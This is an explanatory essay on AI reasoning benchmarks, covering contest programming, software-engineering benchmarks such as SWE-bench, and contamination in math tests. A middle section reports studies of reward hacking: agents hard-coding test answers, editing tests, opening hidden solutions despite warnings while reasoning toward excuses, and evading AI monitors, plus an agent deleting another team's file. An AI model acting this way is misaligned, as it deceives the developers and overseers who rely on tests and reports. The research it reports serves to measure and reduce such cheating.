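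OpenAI says the habit of self-testing emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. Human contestants use the same technique, so the model's training text may have included examples of it, and reinforcement learning may have made it more common. Comparing o3 with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of self-testing, because o3 had far more training.

o3's Codeforces rating still involved selection. OpenAI generated 1,162 attempts per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed. It published the results for every problem, and they add up to 73 solved out of 102. For 11 of the 73, ten attempts picked at random would have had less than an even chance of including a correct one. On 23 of the 29 problems that o3 failed, none of the 1,162 attempts was correct, so better selection could not have helped.

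Problems that are hard for people were not always hard for o3. It solved one problem rated 2,900 in 690 of 1,162 attempts, but solved another, rated 2,000, only once. (A contestant whose rating equals a problem's has about an even chance of solving it.) The best human competitors still did better than o3, solving more than 85% of the problems in contests they entered.

### What olympiad medallists found in the failures

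A rating can combine the model's own ability with the benefit of extra attempts and tools. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online, and gave the models no tools. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the skills it required.

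OpenAI reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues measured 2,116 for the model at high effort, with one attempt and no terminal. At medium effort, its rating rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten. They suspected that tools explained most of the remaining gap to OpenAI's figure, but did not isolate their effect.

At high effort, o4-mini solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model in the test solved any of the hard problems, which are rated above 3,000. o3 wasn't included, but in OpenAI's results it had solved three of 22 problems rated that high, with its tools and 1,162 attempts.

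The medallists sorted problems by what makes them difficult:

| Main difficulty | Example | What the solver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Find the fewest changes that make a short string of 0s and 1s appear inside a long one, with up to a million digits | The fast Fourier transform, a standard method that here counts the mismatches at every position together |
| Logic | Count the ways to split up to 200 numbers into groups so that the gaps between each group's largest and smallest members add up to at most t | A careful derivation of a dynamic programming table small enough to fill in time |
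| Observation | Alice and Bob take turns painting two neighbouring cells white in a row of red and blue ones. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one. Whoever cannot move loses | Noticing that the player with more cells of their colour wins, then finding a repeating pattern that settles ties |

Models did best on problems that needed knowledge or logic. Most models' ratings fell below 1,500 on problems that depended on an observation, including games and problems that require building an object with given properties. All models also struggled when a solution had to handle many special cases. o4-mini's rating dropped to around 1,500 on interactive problems, in which the program must query the judge while it runs.

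Zheng and colleagues then compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. In terms of the small problem above, it was more likely than a person to have the wrong rule for the best run, and less likely to code the right rule incorrectly. 45 more of its programs also failed the examples in the problem statement, which is unsurprising because it couldn't run its code.

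Training models to reason helped more with some kinds of problems than others. On combinatorics, DeepSeek's R1 rated nearly 1,400 points above V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, but its gain on games was among the smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on games with reasoning turned on. Zheng and colleagues asked whether chains of thought are inherently limited on such problems or whether stronger reasoning would eventually overcome the difficulty.

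Games and special cases were, however, among the categories in which o4-mini gained most from ten attempts. According to the medallists, a solver can often guess the rule in these problems, so more attempts allow more guesses. In a contest with hidden tests, a correct guess earns the same points whether or not the solver has proved it.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

Three months later, OpenAI and Google entered systems in the World Finals in Baku, where 139 university teams faced 12 problems. The best team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the results archive CPHOF.

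OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. It competed in the contest's AI track under the same time limit, and the World Finals judge marked its programs alongside the students', according to a statement quoted by VentureBeat. It solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes, but the system would still have finished first because no team solved all 12.

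OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. Willison (2025) reports on his blog that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5's programs solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one. The models could compile and test code but had no internet access.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's system, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems. It took part remotely and started 10 minutes after the students. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran tests and revised their programs after seeing all the attempts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not examine the system. With a combined time of 677 minutes, Gemini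 would have placed second.

Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team did. Liquid flows through a network of ducts to several reservoirs, and the program has to set how far each duct opens so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. The slowest reservoir determines the time, so the aim is to maximize the smallest inflow.

Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a weight, which Lin and Cheng call a priority value. Suppose the weights add up to 1. For any fixed weights, dynamic programming finds the duct settings with the largest weighted average inflow. A weighted average is never less than the smallest value in it, so this maximum is an upper limit on the smallest inflow. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, some setting reaches the limit when the weights are those that make it lowest. The limit is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so the program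 can search for its lowest point by repeatedly discarding regions that can't contain it.

These tools are all well known, but models in Zheng's tests had been bad at observations like recognising that the minimax theorem applies.

### Outscoring the champion at the 2026 IOI

The 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August, had nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online (*China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 on the same tasks during the contest.

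Ultra-CC is a 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA fine-tuned on another model's reasoning traces for contest problems. In each of five rounds, it writes up to 200 programs per task and submits ten that differ from one another. The contest's scoring system returns the points for each subtask. The next round's prompt includes these scores and three earlier programs, chosen to keep the subtasks already solved, target the unsolved ones and preserve variety. The five rounds use all 50 submissions allowed.

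For the last round of the live contest, the system wrote 1,000 programs per task and chose among them by running them on 100 generated inputs, much as o1-ioi had done. NVIDIA also stored the model's parameters at lower precision. On the 2025 IOI tasks, this and related settings made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered the average score of a single attempt from 59.4% to 52.8%. With a fixed time limit, the many additional attempts were worth the loss in quality.

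Ultra-CC's success depends partly on feedback from the scoring system, which the IOI's rules allow. On the 2025 IOI tasks, an earlier version averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, the same procedure raised the average number of problems solved from 9.0 to 9.6.

| Contest | System | Result | Gold threshold | Submissions | Conditions |
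|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 213 of 600 | about 360 | up to 50 per task | Live, on a portal run by an IOI official |
| IOI 2024 | o3 | 395.64 | about 360 | 50 per task | OpenAI's own test, after the contest |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI's models | 12 of 12 | 9 solved | 1 each for 11 problems, 9 for the last | Live, marked by the contest's judge |
| ICPC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 | 9 solved | not given | Live and remote, solutions confirmed by the ICPC |
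| IOI 2025 | Ultra-CC | 502.0 on average | 438.3 | 50 per task | NVIDIA's own test, after the contest |
| IOI 2026 | Ultra-CC, contest version | 535.4 | 361.12 | up to 50 per task | Live, but unofficial and unsupervised |

NVIDIA's run followed the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access, and took place before the tasks became public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. But the IOI did not supervise it, and NVIDIA had far more computing power than the students, using up to 760 graphics processors. If the system wrote all 1,800 programs per task at the average length NVIDIA measured on the 2025 tasks, about 84,000 tokens, it produced roughly 900 million tokens in total.

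The lead over the champion was also not guaranteed. Five later runs with the standard procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.7. The lowest score was just below Xu's.

### Where models stood at the end of 2026

Models have also improved at solving problems in a single attempt. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems on the first attempt, about the same rate as o4-mini had reached on easy problems alone. The researchers did not break the score down by difficulty. On the 2025 IOI, GLM-5.2 averaged 396 of 600 points (66%) with one attempt per task, which is below the gold threshold. Both sets of problems had been public for some time, so some of these models may have seen solutions in training.

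*冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (网易, 2026) describes a Chinese outlet's November 2026 test of three current models on a game problem, the kind that models had found hardest in 2025. The problem came from a Codeforces contest held five days earlier. Two players each have a set of pieces of different sizes. On each turn, a player may pass or hit an opposing piece with one of their own, which removes the smaller piece, or both if they are equal. The first player to run out of pieces loses. The program must determine who wins if both play perfectly. Only one of the 519 contestants solved it, after almost 110 minutes.

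GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both found the same rule. The player whose largest piece is bigger wins, and if the largest pieces are equal, the player with more of them wins. The program has to look further only when the players tie on both size and number. The contestants, though, had two hours to solve seven problems, while the models had only one problem to solve.

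The testers checked both programs against a brute-force solver on 10,000 small positions, with one to four pieces a side, and found no errors. The two programs also gave the same answers on six larger inputs. The testers did not submit either program to Codeforces, so its hidden tests could still expose a mistake they share or a case in which they run too slowly.

Claude Opus 5.5 thought for seven and a half minutes and produced no solution. It had guessed a rule and returned a command to test it with a brute-force program, but the testers had turned its tools off for that run. On an easier problem from the same contest, which 58 people solved, all three models gave answers that matched a brute-force check. On that problem, GPT-6.2 Astra could run commands but not save files, so it had the compiler check its answers without running the program.

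## Reasoning while working on real software

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, but a bug report for an existing project may be a few lines long and leave out cases that matter. The faulty code could be anywhere in the repository, the full collection of the project's files. A model asked to fix the bug works as an agent. It writes some reasoning, takes an action such as searching files, editing code or running tests, reads the output, and reasons again. The output becomes part of the text that the model continues, so its later reasoning can use facts it could not have worked out by thinking longer.

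### One bug, from report to fix

Someone reported to the developers of Django, a framework for building websites in Python, that its login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. In simplified form, the function looked like this:

```
def authenticate(username=None, password=None, **other):
    if username is None:
        username = other.get(LOGIN_FIELD)
    user = find_in_database(username)
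    if user and user.check_password(password):
        return user
```

The second and third lines are there because some sites identify people by something else, such as an email address. The bug is real, and the following session is an invented example of how a model might fix it:

1. The model searches the repository for the function's name and opens the file that contains it.
2. It reasons that if no name arrives at all, the function still looks up "None" in the database. An early exit would prevent this.
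3. It writes a short script that calls the function without a username and counts the queries. The script reports one query, which confirms the bug.
4. It adds a check at the top of the function that returns immediately if `username` is None. The script now reports no queries.
5. It runs the project's existing tests, and one that logs in with an email address fails.
6. It reasons that the email address arrives in `other`, so `username` is still None at the top of the function. The check has to come after the third line.
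7. It moves the check and runs everything again. The script and the tests pass.

The failing test exposed a case the model had overlooked, but the test output showed only that a login had returned no user. The model needed reasoning to trace this to the order of the lines. It would not have needed the test if it had followed an email login through the function before editing. If the project had lacked this test, the faulty fix in step 4 would have looked finished.

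The tests also can't resolve every question the report leaves open. The report's title mentions only the username, but the fix Django's developers adopted also returns early when the password is missing. A model can justify that extension by reasoning that nobody can log in without a password, so the query is pointless in that case too.

### SWE-bench and its successors

This bug is one of the problems in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that takes its tasks from past bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. Each problem has two sets of tests, which the model does not see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in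 the second set pass before the fix and should still pass after it, like the email login above. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

Some of these problems were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 published 500 that passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified. Other benchmarks have followed. The table gives the scores that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have released newer models since.

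| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus 5 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 reviewed problems | 96.0 | not given | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger changes across several files | 79.2 | 69.2 | 64.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 problems in nine programming languages | 89.5 | 84.4 | not given |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Reports with screenshots or design mock-ups | 59.4 | 38.4 | not given |
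| DeepSWE | 113 long tasks written from scratch | 68.8 | 59.0 | 72.7 |
| FrontierCode, main set | Changes that must also meet standards of code quality | 53.4 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| FrontierBench | 74 hard command-line tasks, many in science and engineering | 44.4 | 18.7 | 37.5 |

### Leaked fixes and faulty tests

Opus 5's 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI audited the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require details that are missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for more than the description asks. One description covers a single fault in a function that finds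 roots in modular arithmetic, but the tests cover three.

Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the set was flawed, or 25 to 50 problems. The 82 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly all come from those that were hard for o3, so the whole set may contain more. At 96.0%, Opus 5 fails an average of 20 problems, so it must pass at least 62 of the 82. Models can guess some missing details from a project's naming habits, but such guesses are unlikely to explain all of these passes.

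The other explanation is that models were trained on the original fixes, which are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem over 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of reports or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the fix's new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the report does not ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

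These memories can be imperfect. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as reproducing the exact fix for the login bug, but the printed version makes the same mistake as in step 4, putting the check above the lines that look for the username under another name. A model that remembers this much still has to do some debugging, though far less than one that starts from the bug report.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. An automated review judged 200 problems faulty, and human engineers judged 249 faulty. Some faults make problems unfairly hard, but others make them too easy. For 9.4% of the problems, the fault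 the engineers cited most often was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

DeepSWE avoids the problem of public fixes because its tasks are new. Opus 5's 68.8% on DeepSWE is probably a better guide to its ability than its 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's tasks are also longer, though, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure memorization.

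### Does more thinking help?

On FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored higher with more effort, up to a point. In Anthropic's tests, it scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44% at xhigh, the next setting. Low effort used 64% fewer output tokens than xhigh, and high used 19% fewer. If xhigh uses 100 units of output, moving from low to high added 14 points for 45 more units, and moving from high to xhigh added 5 points for 19 more, which is nearly the same number of tokens per point. At the maximum setting, above xhigh, the model scored 43%, a difference within the noise.

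On Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, Opus 5 scored best at medium effort and did worse above high effort. The benchmark asks for patches that a project could accept without further editing, and grades them with hidden tests and a list of quality criteria, some of them judged by a model. Anthropic found that at higher settings, Opus 5 tended to change more than the task required, for example by reorganising nearby code, and lost points for it. A brief instruction to stay within the task's scope recovered most of the loss, but the published scores come from runs without that instruction.

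Anthropic concludes that this is not mainly a limitation of the model. The instruction's success supports that conclusion by showing that Opus 5 can write the smaller patch at high effort. But a user who doesn't think to add the instruction gets the larger patch and has to review it. Real bug reports rarely say what to leave alone, so deciding that is part of the task.

More work also helps only as far as the feedback is informative. In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests check the result. Anthropic let Opus 5 continue its own code over five sessions, and the pass rate rose from 83% after the first to 93% after the fifth. The model can check any behaviour against the original program, so there is always more to learn by testing.

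*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit when the feedback was narrower. Agents built 30 systems, from a small parser for data files to an operating system kernel with a reference version of about 110,000 lines. They could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features, for example in a database query that joins two tables and groups the results. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

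### Passing tests without solving the task

Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden scores a measure of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. This measure is too broad, because an honest but unfinished program can also have features that work separately and fail together. But some cases were clearly reward hacking, such as an agent that had to write a compiler and produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned the stored answers.

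Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted only clear cases of cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests so that no honest program could pass. In the contest problem about the largest run in a list, for example, one test might expect 5 for the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 and another might expect 6 for the same list. A model could pass by editing the tests, by recognising the test inputs, by counting calls and returning 5 the first time and 6 the second, or by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers found all four methods.

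The models had instructions to stop and report faulty tests rather than modify them. On SWE-bench problems altered so that the tests contradicted the specification, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Letting it end the task by asking for human help cut this to 9%, but the same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect on altered LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, compared with 1% under the strictest prompt. The 92% is partly due to the instruction, which no model could obey in full.

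Cheating rates vary widely between benchmarks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that three commercial agents wrote the expected answers into their code on at most 2.1% of 145 clearly stated problems. They did so on two to four of nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some reasonable solutions. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four newer models on both benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible problems and at most 2% of the EvilGenie problems.

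Roth and colleagues also built their own test. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and software recorded whether the agent opened those files. The table shows how often agents did so under three versions of the prompt.

| Model | No warning (%) | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts (%) | Told not to open solutions or tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
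| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 |

A note in the folder described the files but did not forbid opening them, and engineers routinely read a project's tests, so a model that read the files without being warned was not clearly cheating. In one such run, Opus 5 reported at the end that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The middle column is more troubling and more realistic, because a developer can rarely identify a leak in advance.

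The reasoning between actions shows how some agents got around the warnings. Opus 5 was trying to find an archive's password and had been told not to exploit any leaked information. Its search was going to take hours, so it opened the reference solution, reasoning that the intended method was different from the answer. GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents, and it considered whether running the files there counted as reading them. Both models reasoned towards an excuse for the shortcut. Their reasoning also left a record that helps anyone who reads it, but on the altered SWE-bench problems, Zhong and colleagues found that models acting as monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating.

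### Recent rates

The newest models seem to cheat less. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% with GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

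The scenarios cover more than tests. In one, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are rough (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. But the difference between 1% and 50% is real, and a low rate is evidence that developers can reduce cheating.

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they saw anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

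### What a passed test is worth

A patch can pass its tests without cheating and still be unacceptable to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise a patch after criticism.

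So a pass rate on SWE-bench isn't a reliable estimate of the share of bugs a model would fix to a maintainer's satisfaction. Remembered fixes, weak tests and cheating can make it too high, tests that reject correct work can make it too low, and these errors may not cancel out. They can also distort comparisons between models, since one model may remember more or cheat more often than another.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered problems because they lost the feedback that exposes mistakes like the one in step 4. Making the tests readable but not editable restored honest performance and blocked the cheating method that Claude models used most, but not the other methods. A developer can keep the feedback by giving the agent one set of tests and judging the result with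 another, as Zhao and colleagues did, but someone then has to write the second set from the specification, including the cases that the bug report left out.

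## Recalling solutions or working them out

A high score on an old contest could partly reflect contamination, where the problems were in the model's training data. Contamination already affects SWE-bench scores, because models can reproduce the published fixes.

Suppose a model is asked for the smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x. The answer is 4, at x = 2, which follows from an inequality that olympiad students learn early. The model might have memorized this exact question and its answer, or it might have memorized the method, in which case it can also find the smallest value of x + 9/x, which is 6. But if the original question also requires x to be at least 3, the usual method still gives 4, although x = 2 is no longer allowed. The right answer is 3 + 4/3, or about 4.33. A model that answers 4 has applied a familiar method without checking that it fits the question.

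### Signs that a model has seen the problem

One test for memorization is to cut a problem off partway and ask the model to continue it. The missing numbers and conditions can't be worked out from the rest, so a model that supplies them word for word has almost certainly seen the text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. From that alone, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The rates for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero.

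The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning with random or wrong rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. On arithmetic problems newly generated by a program, only correct rewards improved accuracy. So when a benchmark score rises during training, part of the gain may come from the model getting better at recalling what it has memorized. Many academic studies of reasoning start from Qwen2.5, including s1 and LIMO.

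However, the truncation test can miss contamination. The training data may contain a translation or paraphrase of the problem, or the model may have memorized the solution better than the question.

Another method is to write new problems that match the old ones, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 with about 1,000 word problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the strongest models scored about the same on both. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops in score, as one would expect if memorization caused the gap.

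### Old contests and new ones

Each year's contests provide new problems comparable to earlier ones. *MathArena* (2025) describes tests of 30 models on 149 problems from five contests held in 2025. Each model tried each problem four times soon after the contest, and its score was its average accuracy.

The researchers compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. If the top 10% of students scored at least 60% one year and 50% the next, a model that scored 60% on the first paper should score about 50% on the second. Most models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 paper than this adjustment predicted, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did nearly 60% better. The gap was much smaller on the less well-known Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

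A gap of 10 points would be weak evidence for a single model, because a model that solves 70% of problems has a standard error of about 8 points on a 30-problem exam, and the difference between two exams is even noisier. Models also tend to find the same problems hard, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The contrast with HMMT still makes contamination the most likely explanation, because an error in the adjustment would probably have affected both contests.

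The results OpenAI announced for o1 also came from the 2024 AIME, as did the scores DeepSeek used to track R1-Zero's progress, so both are probably somewhat too high. R1 scored 79.8% on that exam and 70.0% on the 2025 one.

The table shows how models released before the 2025 contests did on them.

| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3 | 18.3 |
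| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| o1, medium effort | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Top 1% of human contestants | 84.4 | 66.8 |

Memorization can't explain these scores, because the exam papers didn't exist when the developers trained the models. o3-mini scored slightly above the top 1% of contestants on both. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is about as large on the new AIME as on the old one. So contamination inflated the scores on old papers, but it accounts for only a small part of the improvement that came with long chains of thought. LIMO, which came out just before the 2025 exam, scored 49.2% on it, so its gains didn't come only from memorizing old benchmarks either.

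A newly written exam can still include problems similar to older ones. *MathArena* used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were easy, and *MathArena* concluded that they did not affect the overall results. The Stanford Math Tournament gave even better protection against recall, because its organisers had not yet published the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 84.9% and 88.7% on it, compared with 77.0% for the top 1% of contestants.

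Developers can also contaminate a benchmark without training on it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best AIME score, that score will be slightly too high. Testing on a contest held after the release avoids this problem too.

The 2026 results pass the same test, since that year's IMO problems and the Codeforces game problem were new when models solved them. A new problem can still resemble old ones, though, and the committees that choose contest problems can reject one for this reason only if they notice the resemblance.

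### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers test whether a model relies on resemblance to familiar problems by altering problems it probably knows. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The strongest model they tested, o1-preview, fell only from 94.9% on GSM8K to 92.7%. Harder arithmetic may explain some of the small losses, since the new numbers could be larger than the originals.

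Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185. With such additions, o1-preview's accuracy fell to 77.4%, and some weaker models lost far more. School word problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so using every number usually works. People make this mistake too, and it is unclear how much of the drop comes from a failure to reason and how much from wrongly assuming that every detail matters.

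*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, separates the effect of changing a problem's numbers from the effect of changing the method it requires. The researchers wrote a simple and a hard version of each of 279 problems, taken from the hardest in the MATH benchmark. The original method still works on the simple version, like x + 9/x in the example above, but not on the hard one, like the version that requires x to be at least 3. Accuracy fell little on the simple versions, but on the hard ones it fell by 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The hard versions may just be harder problems, which would explain part of the drop, but the researchers also found models applying the original method where it no longer worked.

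In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Kai Yan and colleagues changed one phrase in elementary-school puzzles so that the well-known answer became wrong but the problem remained easy. Models as strong as o1 and R1 could lose about 60% of their performance. The puzzles needed little calculation, so a lack of ability can't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4 and R1 made the same kind of mistake on the birthday-paradox questions of Gema and colleagues.

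All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well be misled less often. The tests are harder on a model than contests are, because the altered problems are designed so that the most likely guess is wrong. A model can do badly on them and still solve new olympiad problems. But systematic reasoning includes checking that a method fits the problem, and the models of that period did not do this reliably.

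### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an unsolved problem seems to rule out recall, provided the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching published papers, which was useful, but it had not worked them out itself.

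The results of 2026 are different. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces them from May, when an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In early October it published hundreds of results at once.

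These included a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than known algorithms do is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. Its central construction was "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike either of the two codes specialists would have expected. She suspected a more natural proof might exist.

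Moshkovitz's reaction is good evidence against recall, because an expert on that literature would probably have recognised a proof pieced together from a known attempt. The evidence is limited, though. She complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, so even she couldn't yet tell which steps were new. According to Aaronson, people had understood almost none of the results published that day.

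### A gap between two kinds of circuit

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both have one term for each of the n! ways to pick one entry from every row and column, and they differ only in that half the determinant's terms have a minus sign.

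Those signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so a program can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries, in about n³ steps. The same row operation can change the permanent, and the best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2^n steps. Valiant conjectured that no circuit made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of gates that grows only polynomially in n.

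Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that such a circuit needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates, and OpenAI's shows exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). The symbol Ω stands for "at least some constant times". To see why the first bound beats every polynomial, ignore the constant and write it as

exp(log^(4/3) n) = n^(log^(1/3) n).

The exponent grows with n, whereas in a polynomial it is fixed, but the growth is very slow. With a constant of 1, the exponent is about 2.4 when n is a million and doesn't reach 10 until n has more than 400 digits. The bound is therefore far below the 2^n steps of the best known method, and most of the gap between them is still open.

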